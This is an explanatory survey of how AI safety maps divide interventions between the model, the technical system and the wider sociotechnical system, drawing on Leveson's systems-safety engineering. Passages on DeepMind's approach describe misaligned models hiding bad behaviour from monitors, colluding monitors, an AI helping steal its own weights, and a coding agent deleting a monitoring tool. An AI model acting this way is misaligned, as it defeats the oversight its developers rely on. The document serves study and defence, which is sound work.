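# Model-level and system-level views in maps of AI safety interventions

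## What counts as the model, and what counts as the system?

AI safety is the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. It includes work as different as cleaning training data, testing chatbots for dangerous knowledge and writing rules for how a company reports accidents. Researchers, AI companies and governments organise this work in maps, which are lists, tables or diagrams that sort safety measures, or interventions, by the part of the AI they act on or the stage at which they act. Many of these maps centre on the trained model and treat safety as something to build into it. Engineers who work on aircraft, chemical plants and nuclear reactors tend instead to treat safety as a property of a whole arrangement of machines, software, people and organisations, a view found above all in the work of Nancy Leveson at MIT.

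Both groups talk about "systems", and they often mean different things by the word.

### Three nested boundaries

The innermost boundary encloses the AI model, the trained network. It is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turns inputs into outputs. A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or send an email on its own; other software has to act on the text it produces.

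The technical system consists of the model and its scaffold, tools, filters and user interface. The scaffold, which many papers call a harness, gives the model its instructions and context, looks in its output for requests to use a tool, runs the requests that the rules permit, and feeds the results back for the next round. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) represents the setup it tests as S = (M, H, E), for model, harness and environment. The environment is whatever the agent's actions can change, such as files, databases and web pages. At each turn, the harness builds an observation from the current state of the environment, and the model responds with text and sometimes a request to act. The harness checks the request and carries it out, and the environment moves to a new state.

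The notation is useful because it lets M stay fixed while H varies. The same model can do things with a full command line that it cannot do with three simple file tools, and it cannot corrupt a file if it has no way to write one. Bisconti and colleagues ran office scenarios in which a string of harmless edits leads up to a risky one, and counted how often the agent left a file in an unsafe state. When they ran GPT-5.3 through OpenAI's Codex software, the rate fell to 3.8%, but the agent also did less of its legitimate work, which may explain part of the improvement.

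The third boundary is the sociotechnical system, which includes the technical system, its users and operators, the organisations that build and run it, and their rules. Where to draw this boundary is a matter of judgement. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, a guide to the hazard analysis that Leveson built on her accident model STAMP, call a system an abstraction that the analyst conceives. They advise including the parts over which the designers have some control. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, use a broader definition of "AI system" that covers review procedures, procurement, individual incentives, cultural beliefs, and political and economic forces, as well as data pipelines and user interfaces.

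The boundaries also depend on who is asking. Lu and Bengio (2026) point out in *AI Safety* that someone may vouch for the safety of a model alone or of an agent with its own scaffold and guardrails, and that either can become a component of a larger system. A bank that buys a complete coding agent will probably see it as one part among many, although the agent's developer treated it as a system.

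### Two senses of "system-level"

In much of the AI literature, "system-level" refers to what surrounds the model in deployment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, uses the term this way. Its model-level measures against misuse are safety post-training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and capability suppression, which tries to remove a dangerous ability altogether. Its system-level measures are monitoring and access restrictions. These can involve staff, who may audit outputs by hand and vet users, but the paper does not study the organisation itself. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a full treatment would have to consider the "broader sociotechnical context", such as races between developers, but they put those governance questions out of scope.

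*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, uses the same technical sense. Its glossary defines an AI system as one or more models combined with other components, "such as user interfaces or content filters", to make an application. The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 used the same definition, and Dobbe (2025) objected to it in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, arguing that it describes only a technical subsystem. Dobbe argues that the definition therefore leaves out measures such as working protocols, training requirements for users and outright bans, which act on things outside that subsystem.

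Safety engineers use the wider sense of "system". In *Safety-III*, Leveson (2026) treats a systems approach as covering physical, social and organisational aspects together. Casper and colleagues also use this sense a few pages after their glossary, in a section on "system safety assessment" that covers processes and incentives inside organisations. Their example is a company that finds worrying behaviour in its AI and may either escalate the problem quickly or play it down in favour of other priorities. This section is compatible with the glossary only if the reader takes "system safety" to mean more than the safety of an "AI system".

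The definition matters because a developer that announces system-level safeguards may mean only a classifier and a login check. Readers of the announcement would not learn who reads the classifier's alerts, or what happens when one arrives overnight. "System-level intervention" is an adequate broad name for any measure placed outside the model, as long as the speaker says whether the term includes people and organisations.

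### A coding agent and eight interventions

An example makes the boundaries easier to see. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) uses public documents to reconstruct a generic AI company that lets an AI agent write code for the company's software. An engineer gives the agent a task. The agent reads the existing code, writes changes and runs commands, and the engineer submits the result for review. Changes that pass are added to the codebase, the software the company runs on. Because the agent has write access, its mistakes can outlast the session, and the code it edits may include tools the company uses to test and monitor AI.

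Carlucci and colleagues assume that the company has several safeguards: a human ordinarily reviews agent-written code before it is added to the codebase, most commands outside a pre-approved list need human approval, at least some agents run in restricted environments, and staff have channels for reporting concerns. The table lists some of these controls alongside measures that act on the model.

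| Intervention | What it does for the coding agent | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Developers remove material such as working malware from the training data | Model |
| Safety training | Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests | Model |
| Capability tests | Evaluators measure what the model can do, for example whether it can exploit security flaws | Model |
| Output filter | A separate program scans proposed code and commands and blocks dangerous ones | Technical system |
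| Tool permissions | The scaffold limits which files the agent can change and which commands it can run | Technical system |
| Human code review | An engineer reads each change before it joins the codebase | Sociotechnical system |
| Incident reporting | Staff report odd behaviour to a team that investigates it | Sociotechnical system |
| Authority to halt deployment | A person or committee can take the agent out of use | Sociotechnical system |

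Some of these placements are less tidy than they look in the table. A capability test of a coding agent needs tools and a scaffold to run at all, and Casper and colleagues warn that results may depend substantially on how evaluators configure the system. A so-called model test is therefore often a test of the model in one particular scaffold. Tool permissions are software, but somebody has to write the list of permitted commands and revise it as the work changes. On the authority to halt, Carlucci and colleagues found that public documents describe a power to pause, restrict or reroute a deployment without naming anyone who holds it. The companies may well have assigned someone without disclosing it.

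### Loss, hazard and emergent property

Safety engineers start with the losses they want to avoid. Leveson and Thomas define a loss as any outcome that the system's stakeholders consider unacceptable. Losses include death and injury, and may include a leak of sensitive information or a failed mission. Carlucci and colleagues list six losses for their AI company and concentrate on two: the loss of proprietary information, and the loss of human control over the company's own infrastructure or codebase. This loss of control can happen gradually, without any dramatic failure.

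Both are losses from the company's point of view. A list of society's losses would be different. If someone steals a powerful model, the company loses intellectual property, while everyone else may face the model's uncontrolled spread. Carlucci and colleagues deliberately keep these two viewpoints separate and limit their analysis to the company, because mixing them would blur the boundary of the system under study.

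A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are bad enough. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a nuclear plant. Its engineers cannot control the wind or move the nearest city, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material, so the release is the hazard. It may harm nobody if the wind is blowing out to sea. They insist that a hazard should describe the whole system, never a single component. "Brake failure" is a possible cause of a hazard, and by the same reasoning, so is "the output filter missed a piece of malicious code." The hazards that Carlucci and colleagues give for the coding agent include safeguards that do not match the deployed model's actual capabilities or autonomy.

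Suppose the company's filter, permissions and review rules suited last year's model, and the company now installs a much stronger model without changing these safeguards. The mismatch between the new model and the old safeguards creates a hazard, even if the new model scores better than the old one on every safety test. An inspector who looked only at the model or only at the safeguards would not find it.

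That makes it an emergent property, one that depends on how parts interact and that nobody can determine from any part alone. Weight is different. Leveson and Thomas observe that one can find the weight of a complicated object by weighing the pieces separately and adding up the results. That works because a piece weighs the same on the scales as it does in the machine. Safety often can't be assessed this way, since a part may behave differently when combined with others, or behave exactly as before and become dangerous because of what now surrounds it. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) shows formally that AI agents that are provably safe individually can still behave unsafely as a group.

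### Where a measure sits and what a safety claim covers

Talk of "levels" runs together two questions. One is where a measure sits. The other is what someone is claiming to be safe.

The output filter sits outside the model, so Shah and colleagues would count it as system-level. Yet the team that builds it may test it as a single component, by feeding it dangerous code samples and counting how many it blocks. The resulting percentage describes only the filter. To conclude that the company keeps control of its codebase, the team would also need to know whether engineers read changes less carefully because they trust the filter, whether anybody looks into the blocked attempts, and whether the agent can edit the filter's code.

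A test of the model can also inform a decision about the system. A company may run a capability test to decide whether to tighten permissions before a new model goes into use. The test examines the model, but it then supports a claim about the fit between the model and its safeguards. Nobody could check for the mismatch hazard without some measurement of what the model can do.

Leveson and Dobbe both distinguish reliability from safety. Leveson notes that a gun that fires every time is equally reliable in an empty desert and a crowded shopping mall, but firing it is safe only in the desert. Dobbe applies this distinction to AI, arguing that one can analyse reliability at the level of the model, whereas safety depends on the system in which the model works. Dobbe also argues that a system can be safe without perfect parts. For example, aviation weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, but flights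 remain safe because crews get live measurements and train for sudden changes. Kroll and colleagues likewise treat scores on safety and alignment benchmarks as properties of a component, which are necessary for responsible design but can't establish safety by themselves.

Ambiguity about what a safety claim covers has already caused trouble. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Google DeepMind published one arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), written by outside reviewers, found it unclear whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its scaffolds, long-term memory, tools and guardrails. It was also unclear whether "internal deployment"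 meant use within the AI laboratory or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. Evidence that a model alone cannot do much damage does little to show that the same model is safe with write access to a search engine's code.

### What a map of interventions is for

People draw maps of safety work mainly to decide what to do next. Shah and colleagues present the research areas they judge most important for a leading AI company to invest in. Casper and colleagues hope to inform research funding and identify areas that need more investment. A newcomer might use these maps to choose a research topic, and a government might use them to see what nobody is working on.

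Sorting safety measures by where they apply helps people choose and fund research. Grants go to teams with particular skills, and people who can filter a training set can seldom redesign code review. Sorting also lets a funder compare two proposals for better output filters without first settling what makes a whole company safe.

Gaps are harder to spot. If nobody works on incident reporting, a map with a box for it will show that box empty. But if the company in the example funded all eight interventions and its safeguards still no longer fit its model, no box would be empty. A map might deal with this in several ways, such as by giving the fit between measures its own heading, so readers have to check how each map divides up the field.

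## How do existing maps of AI safety sort their interventions?

The early maps were lists of technical problems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Dario Amodei and colleagues, 2016) set out five, such as how to stop a learning system from gaming its reward. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021) grouped problems under robustness, monitoring, alignment and "systemic safety". Systemic safety included using machine learning to strengthen the environment in which AI operates, for example through cyber-defence.

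Later maps cover more. Some sort risks, while others sort research topics, tests or protective measures. We can use the coding agent to compare them by asking where each map would place the hazard that arises when a company installs a much stronger model but keeps last year's safeguards.

### Google DeepMind sorts risks by who intends the harm

Google DeepMind's map, by Shah and colleagues, covers only severe harms, those "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". A fatal crash of a self-driving car would not count, since human drivers already cause fatal crashes regularly. The map divides risks into four areas, mainly by who, if anyone, intends harm. Shah and colleagues sorted risks this way because defences against a hostile person differ a good deal from defences against a hostile AI.

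In misuse, a user deliberately has the AI cause harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the AI itself knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. A mistake is harm that the AI causes without knowing it, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. Structural risks arise among several people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented the harm.

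Whether a harm counts as misalignment or a mistake depends on whether the AI caused it "knowingly", a word Shah and colleagues use broadly: an AI "knows" whatever is present in the AI or its training process, including a bias that it could not put into words but that researchers could detect in its internal activity. If an AI jokes about death to a user at a funeral, and nobody told it about the funeral, the joke is a mistake because the reason for the harm lies in the surroundings. An AI that rejects loan applicants because part of the model responds to their membership of a minority group is misaligned, since the reason lies inside the model.

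Shah and colleagues trace misalignment to specification gaming, in which training rewards something its designers did not want, and goal misgeneralisation, in which the AI learns an unintended goal that fits the training data but leads to bad behaviour in new situations. They hold that both are properties of the AI itself, not its deployment, so examining the model is enough to assess misalignment for specific inputs. They write that establishing safety from misuse, mistakes or structural risks requires looking at the broader deployment context.

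None of the other maps compared here includes such an explicit argument for treating the model as the thing that is safe or unsafe. However, the qualification about specific inputs leaves some room for context. Shah and colleagues also observe that a model may pursue harmless goals in some deployments and harmful ones in others, and the deployment largely determines which inputs the model receives.

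### Two lines of defence

Shah and colleagues' map develops defences only for misuse and misalignment. To counter misuse, the developer first tests whether the model has a dangerous capability. If it does, the developer adds safety training, monitoring and access restrictions, and secures the weights against theft. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, then tries to get past these protections. The map also includes "societal readiness" measures, which act outside the developer's own product, such as using AI to find and patch weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

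The first line of defence against misalignment is to train a model that pursues the intended goals. This is difficult because people may be unable to judge the work of a model more capable than they are. Amplified oversight uses AI to help them. For example, two copies of a model might show a human judge flaws in each other's answers. Developers train the model on the resulting judgements, then look for situations in which it would still behave badly and train on those too.

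The second line is designed on the assumption that this training has failed. The developer treats the model as an untrusted insider, limits what it can reach, and runs it in isolated environments. A monitor that uses little compute screens the model's outputs and passes the most suspicious ones to a more capable monitor that uses more. Together, the two lines are an example of defence in depth, the use of several protections so that one can still work when another fails.

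The map includes some interactions between these protections. If developers use the monitor's verdicts to train the model, the model may learn to hide its bad behaviour instead of stopping it, so an attempt to improve the first line of defence would weaken the second. An AI monitor may also be misaligned and withhold reports about the model it watches. Shah and colleagues propose testing the model and its safeguards together through "control evaluations", in which a red team trains or prompts the model to attempt harm and observes how far it gets.

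People appear as overseers, auditors and red-teamers, but the developer's own organisation has no heading on the map.

### Why mistakes and structural risks are out of scope

Shah and colleagues give several reasons for setting mistakes aside. Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and they expect it to work about as well for AI. Defences that can withstand a deliberate attacker should also stop accidents. More capable AI should make fewer mistakes, and developers are working on capability anyway.

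They see two settings in which a mistake could still be catastrophic. An AI doing scientific research might develop a destructive technology without recognising the danger, and armed forces under competitive pressure might deploy AI despite the risks. They also suggest that developers who need greater assurance keep AI out of extreme-stakes situations, check each action with a "shield" before it takes effect, and deploy in stages.

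Shah and colleagues leave out structural risks for different reasons. These risks build up slowly enough that, in principle, there is plenty of time to counteract them. Examples include AI companions that draw people away from human relationships, and AI systems that gradually take over political and economic responsibilities. Each problem tends to need its own approach, often involving new norms or institutions that a single developer can't supply, and what counts as a solution may be a political question. Shah and colleagues think their technical work will still help, because a government that wants models to follow a rule needs developers who know how to train them to do so. They describe the technical side as "only half of the picture" and call governance at least as important.

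They also warn that the four areas are "not a categorization", because the areas overlap and do not cover everything. For example, a misaligned AI might recruit a criminal to help it steal its own weights, which would combine misalignment with misuse. They would handle such cases mainly with the measures from each area, and leave measures designed for combinations to future work.

If the coding agent's new model deletes one of the company's monitoring tools, which last year's permissions still allow it to touch, the classification depends on whether the model "knew" that its developer would object. If it did, the case is misalignment, and the second line of defence should have caught it. If it did not, the case is a mistake and falls outside the paper's scope. Neither case is a structural risk, because tighter permissions on that one system would have prevented the deletion. The definition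 of structural risk is therefore narrower than "an accident with several causes", since an accident that required three failures at once would not qualify if repairing any one of them would have been enough to prevent it.

### The Singapore Consensus sorts research by stage

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also follows a defence-in-depth model, but its headings are stages of work. Risk assessment informs decisions about building and releasing AI. Development covers specifying what a system should do, building it, and checking that it meets the specification. Control covers monitoring the system and intervening once it exists. The fourth area, societal resilience, became a separate heading in 2026 because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. It covers monitoring AI across society, responding to incidents, and building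 infrastructure to identify and trace AI agents.

Most of the topics concern AI systems in the technical sense. The risk assessment section covers organisations under "system safety assessment", one of its five headings. The contributors write that most safety-related failures stem partly from problems in how organisations identify and address risks, not merely from design flaws. Such an assessment would check whether a critical system keeps working as intended despite human error, an insider threat or a component failure. It would also look for risks that arise when several AI systems and people interact.

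An outdated set of safeguards around a new model would fit well under this heading, but the contributors report that audits of system safety and organisational safety "are not common" in AI. They give the subject less than a page, compared with about three for evaluations of AI systems, probably because there is little practice to describe.

A companion report on AI agents covers operation in more depth. Its ten principles include human oversight, the ability to interrupt an agent, and the stability of groups of agents. The contributors spread responsibility for these principles across developers, deployers, cloud providers and open-source projects, and conclude that no single actor can ensure that agents are reliable and secure. They consider some principles more mature than others, and list multi-agent systems and agent supply chains among the subjects that still need the most research.

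### Three layers of context for safety tests

A different group at Google DeepMind had already based a map on ideas from systems-safety engineering. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) cites Leveson for the view that assessing parts one by one is inadequate where software and people interact freely. The map sorts evaluations, meaning tests and studies of risk, into three layers, each with more context than the last.

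The first layer is capability. Evaluators look at what an AI system produces and at technical parts such as its training data and filters. Weidinger and colleagues define an AI system here as a base model, with or without further training and filters, so evaluators are often testing little more than the model. The second layer is human interaction, which covers who uses the system, for what purpose, and how it affects them. The third is systemic impact, which covers the system's effect on the settings where people use it, from a single clinic to a whole economy.

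Their example is misinformation. A capability test can measure how often a model states falsehoods. A user study can examine whether people believe them, which depends on who is reading and on whether the application labels its output as synthetic. Whether trust in the news declines depends on institutions such as fact-checkers, which neither the test nor the user study would normally include.

The boundaries between the layers are gradual, and later layers can also affect earlier ones. For example, the opinions of the people who label training data can shape what a model does. Evaluators can work on all three layers at the same time, and Weidinger and colleagues argue that a comprehensive assessment must combine the results.

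A study of engineers who skim the coding agent's changes because they trust it would belong to the second layer. The effect on the company's software might belong to the third. The company's reporting channels and its authority to halt the agent are harder to place, because they are ways for an organisation to control AI, while the third layer mainly covers AI's effects on organisations. Weidinger and colleagues mention organisational governance as a matter for broader safety audits, which can include evaluations.

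They also counted the evaluations in each layer that they knew of by 10 October 2023. According to Google DeepMind's announcement of the work (2023), 85.6% of the evaluations concerned capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact.

*Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by much of the same group, found a similar imbalance. It reviewed more than 200 evaluations from academic databases and company documents, published between January 2018 and December 2023. Most examined a model's outputs in isolation. Studies of interaction and wider impact were more common for some harms, including environmental damage and the loss of human autonomy.

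Rauh and colleagues suggest several causes. AI researchers know and favour automated benchmarks, and companies publish mainly capability tests when they announce a model. Outsiders can query a commercial model through its public interface but usually can't inspect its filters or training data. Both counts are about three years old, and both give a small benchmark the same weight as a long field study. They show which kinds of test existed but give little indication of how much effort went into each.

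### An inventory of 831 protective measures

The most detailed of these maps, *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025), covers what organisations could do about risk. This MIT-led study extracted 831 measures from 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025, including government guidance, research reports and a Californian bill. The researchers tried sorting the measures by stage of development, by who carries them out, by the risk they address, and by whether they act on the technical model or on human behaviour. A mixture of the first and last schemes accommodated the most measures. After three rounds of revision, the scheme had four categories and 23 subcategories.

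| Category | Examples of what it contains | Measures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational process | Testing and auditing, data governance, monitoring after release | 295 | 36% |
| Governance and oversight | Risk management, board oversight, protection of whistleblowers | 248 | 30% |
| Transparency and accountability | Documentation, disclosure of risks, incident reporting | 171 | 21% |
| Technical and security | Securing weights, model alignment, filtering of content | 101 | 12% |
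| Unclassified | Safety culture, "avoiding hype" | 16 | 2% |

Most of the measures in this map concern organisations and their procedures. Model alignment, which Shah and colleagues place in their first line of defence, accounts for only nine of the 831 measures and appears in five of the 13 documents. Saeri and colleagues caution that frequency does not show how important a measure is or how widely companies have adopted it. The shares also depend heavily on how finely each document divides its advice. Two government publications, one American and one British, supplied 373 of the measures, or 45%.

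Saeri and colleagues left some items unclassified. They define a mitigation as an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk, and they found that a broad condition such as "safety culture" is hard to translate into separate actions. The fit between a company's safeguards and its current model is a similar condition. The coding agent's permissions would go under access management and its code review probably under testing, but the taxonomy has no category for the mismatch between these safeguards and the new model. Saeri and colleagues state that their taxonomy does not cover how measures interact, and they recommend research on how the actions of different parties reinforce or counteract each other.

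### Models and systems in EU law

The European Union's AI Act sets separate legal duties for models and systems. Companies that supply general-purpose models must document them and give technical information to firms that build on them. Extra duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which Article 51, as Apollo Research (2024) quotes it, ties to "high impact capabilities". Suppliers of these models must evaluate them, reduce their risks, secure them and report serious incidents. "Systemic" here refers to large-scale effects and has little to do with systems engineering. The duties for AI systems depend mostly on how the system is used. The supplier of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must manage its risks and design it so that people can oversee it. The organisation that uses the system must assign competent people to oversee it. A coding agent that works on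 a company's own software would probably fall outside the high-risk list, so the heaviest duties would apply to the model inside it.

### Where the work has gone

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) sorts 1,178 papers on safety and reliability into eight subjects, with help from an OpenAI model. The papers came from five AI companies and six American universities and were published between January 2020 and March 2025. Company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, both of which the paper classes as pre-deployment work.

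Only 4% of the company papers and 6% of the university papers dealt with high-stakes deployment issues, such as medical and financial uses, persuasion or misinformation. Strauss and colleagues found these papers by searching titles and abstracts for keywords, so they may have missed some. They also could not count what companies learn from monitoring their own products but don't publish. Even so, alignment is one of the main subjects of companies' published safety research, while in the MIT inventory it is a single category with about 1% of the measures in policy documents.

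*Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) found that few tests spanned several turns of conversation, and that most of those assumed a user with bad intentions. Tests that assume this would miss an engineer who slowly comes to rely too much on a coding agent.

Little public information exists about the safety of AI agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used agents, nearly all of which run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Only four came with safety evaluations specific to the agent, and 135 of the 240 safety-related entries had no public information. Developers may well have run tests they did not publish, but a company that buys one of these agents could still have safety results for the model and none for the product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise describes evaluations of agents'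 reliability as limited and unstandardised, and finds little empirical evidence on how agents behave towards one another.

Tests of the model have gaps too. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) compared benchmark questions with 13 capabilities listed in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. It found no questions on three of them: evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, and AI research. This finding applies to one collection of benchmarks. The Singapore Consensus cites several experiments on autonomous replication and resistance to shutdown, so researchers have studied at least some of these abilities by other means.

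### The maps compared

| Map | What its headings are | What it treats as safe or unsafe | Where operators and organisations go | Where interactions go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Four areas of risk, with model-level and system-level defences for two of them | The model, for misalignment; the model in its deployment, for the other areas | Staff as overseers and auditors; wider governance out of scope | Between a model and its monitors, under misalignment; among many parties, under structural risks, out of scope |
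| The Singapore Consensus | Four stages: risk assessment, development, control, societal resilience | Mainly the technical system | "System safety assessment", one of five headings under risk assessment | The same heading, and multi-agent stability in the companion report |
| Weidinger and colleagues | Three layers of evaluation: capability, human interaction, systemic impact | The AI system in its context of use | Users in the second layer; affected organisations in the third; internal governance left to wider audits | Between people and AI in the second layer; between AI and society in the third |
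| Saeri and colleagues | Four categories of protective action, with 23 subcategories | No single unit; each entry is an action against a risk | Throughout, especially under governance and operational process | Not assessed |
| EU AI Act | Separate duties for general-purpose models and for AI systems | The model, by its capabilities; the system, mostly by its use | Duties on suppliers and on organisations that use high-risk systems | Partly through the information that model suppliers must pass on |

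## Why do safety engineers say that safety belongs to the whole system?

Weidinger and colleagues borrowed from Leveson the idea that checking parts one by one is not enough. That idea came out of a long argument about what causes accidents. From the 1930s on, engineers mostly explained an accident as a chain of events in which one failure set off the next. In Leveson's alternative, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), accidents result from inadequate control over how the parts behave, separately and together.

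### Accidents as chains of failures

In 1931 Heinrich pictured an accident as a row of falling dominoes, with a person's mistake as one of them. According to Leveson's opening chapter of *An STPA Primer* (2013), later authors added dominoes for poor supervision and weak management but still described an accident as a chain of events.

Leveson and Thomas illustrate the chain with a metal tank. Moisture gets in and causes corrosion, the corrosion weakens the metal, the tank bursts under pressure, and flying fragments injure someone. Engineers can break this chain at any link. They might use a metal that doesn't corrode, make the walls thicker than necessary, or put up a screen to catch the fragments.

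Two widely used methods follow from this view. In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers list the ways each part can fail and work out what each failure would do to the rest of the machine. In fault tree analysis, they start with the event they want to avoid and work out which failures could produce it, joining them with AND where all must happen and OR where one is enough. If a reactor overheats only when two pumps both fail, and each pump fails once in 1,000 attempts to start it, the tree gives a probability of 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. If either failure is enough, the probability is about two in 1,000.

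The one-in-a-million figure is right only if the pumps fail independently. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft battery whose manufacturer had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered the aircraft's smoke-clearing system, so the valves that should have directed the smoke outside could not move.

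Leveson thinks earlier engineers were reasonable to analyze a machine by splitting it into parts. This works well when the parts operate independently and do not affect one another through feedback, conditions that held closely enough for the electromechanical machines of the 1960s. Designers could test those machines thoroughly, and most of the remaining problems were random wear and breakage. Software doesn't wear out, but it can do exactly what its programmers intended and still cause an accident because they intended the wrong thing.

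### Why reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary

In engineering, reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements for a given time under given conditions. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) uses the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander to argue that reliable parts do not guarantee safety.

The Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999 and was never heard from again. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), by a review board at the laboratory that managed the mission, traces the probable cause to a false signal from the landing legs. Each leg had a sensor to detect contact with the ground. The legs swung out about 1,500 metres above the surface, and the jolt could trigger a sensor for a few hundredths of a second. The software read the sensors 100 times a second and recorded a touchdown after two positive readings in a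 row, so the jolt could register as a touchdown.

The software was supposed to ignore touchdown signals until the lander was 40 metres above the surface. At that height it checked for faulty sensors, but the false signal had stopped long before, so the sensors passed. The touchdown it had recorded earlier was still in memory, so it shut off the engines, and the lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second, or 50 miles an hour. The board had little doubt that this happened, but could not confirm it because the lander sent no data during its descent.

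In Leveson's reading, the legs and the software both met their requirements, and the fault lay in how they interacted. The JPL report complicates this a little, because the requirements for the whole spacecraft did forbid the software to use the sensor data too early. The separate software specification omitted that requirement, so testers who worked from the specification had no reason to check it. The software therefore met its own specification but violated the requirements for the whole spacecraft.

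A more reliable sensor or code that followed its requirements more closely would not have solved the problem. The false signal was normal for this type of sensor, and a test in June 1997 had revealed it. Two weeks later, reviewers went through the touchdown code without the engineer responsible for the sensors. A test of the whole lander in 1998 missed the problem because someone had wired the sensors wrongly, and technicians corrected the wiring without deploying the legs again. The team building the next lander fixed the software with one line of code.

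The other half of Leveson's argument is that a system can be safe with unreliable parts, which Dobbe illustrated with weather forecasts. Old railway signals are a simpler case. A signalman raised and lowered the signal's arm by pulling a cable, and designers weighted the arm so that it dropped to "stop" if the cable broke. Broken cables would therefore delay trains but not cause collisions.

The railway example has limits. The design can tolerate poor cables, but it still needs a weight that works and a safe state to fall back on. An aircraft in flight cannot stop as a train can, so its engines have to be reliable.

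### Constraints, controllers and process models

If safety is not the same as reliability, engineers need a different design goal. In STAMP they start with safety constraints, which are limits on the system's behaviour. *Engineering a Safer World* gives the example of a chemical reactor whose temperature must stay below a certain level. The designers choose to cool it with a condenser, so water must flow through the condenser whenever catalyst enters the reactor. If software controls the valves, it must keep the water valve open whenever the catalyst valve is open. This requirement comes from a danger to the whole plant, so an engineer who began by listing ways the software might crash could easily miss it.

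Each constraint needs a controller, someone or something that enforces it. Leveson arranges controllers in a hierarchy called a control structure. Legislators and regulators set limits for companies, managers set them for engineers and operators, and operators or software control the machinery. Instructions go down the hierarchy and information about their effects comes back up. One hierarchy covers developing a product, another covers operating it, and the two are linked. For instance, an aircraft manufacturer has to tell airlines the assumptions in its safety analysis about how they would fly the plane, and airlines have to report what happens in service. Leveson uses "control" broadly to include physical barriers, maintenance procedures, insurance policies and workplace habits.

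Every controller also needs a process model, a picture of the thing it controls, and uses feedback to keep that picture up to date. (The term doesn't refer to trained AI models.) A thermostat's process model can consist of the current temperature, the desired temperature and a rule or two about heating. An air traffic controller's is far more complicated and is mostly in the controller's head.

Many accidents happen because a controller's process model, its picture of the system's state, is wrong. The Mars lander's software had recorded a touchdown that had not happened. In 1987 the captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left port believing the bow doors were closed when they were open. The commands they gave would have been sensible if their process models had been correct. A mistaken process model can lead a controller to give a dangerous command, fail to give a necessary one,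 give a command at the wrong time, or end one too soon or too late.

### Where a control loop can break

A basic control loop consists of a controller, the actuators that carry out its commands, the process under control, and the sensors that send measurements back to the controller. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) uses STAMP to re-examine a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Staff were restarting a unit after replacing the catalyst pellets in its reactors. One step was to warm the reactors with ethylbenzene, a liquid that everyone believed could not react with the catalyst. It did react, gas built up faster than the relief devices could release it, and a reactor exploded.

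The table follows the loop in which operators and an automated control system managed the restart.

| Part of the loop | How it can break | What happened at Moerdijk |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions from above | They are wrong or incomplete | The work instructions left out the nitrogen flow, which people thought unimportant |
| Rules for choosing an action | They do not suit the situation | The automated system suited normal running and did not stop the process when temperature and pressure became unsafe |
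| Process model | It does not match reality | Operators and designers thought a runaway reaction was impossible, and operators took the alarms for a normal part of starting up |
| Actuators | Commands do not take effect | Staff could not work three containment valves remotely, and the fire kept them from reaching the valves at once |
| Controlled process | It changes or behaves unexpectedly | The composition of the catalyst had changed over time, and nobody had tested the new version with ethylbenzene |
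| Sensors and feedback | Information is missing, wrong or late | There were too few temperature sensors to detect hotspots, and operators could not see how fast the temperature was rising |
| Other controllers | They work against each other | An automatic device closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, while operators went on heating the reactor |

The plant's protective devices worked as designed until the pressure burst the reactor. The operators made mistakes, such as adding heat when the reactor was already too hot, but they also followed incorrect instructions. The belief that the catalyst was harmless affected several rows of the table. It shaped the instructions, the operators' expectations and the designers' view of what could go wrong.

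An analysis like this is made with hindsight, and it depends on what investigators asked at the time. Leveson had to guess at some of the managers' reasons because the official report did not give them.

### Why managers and regulators belong in the diagram

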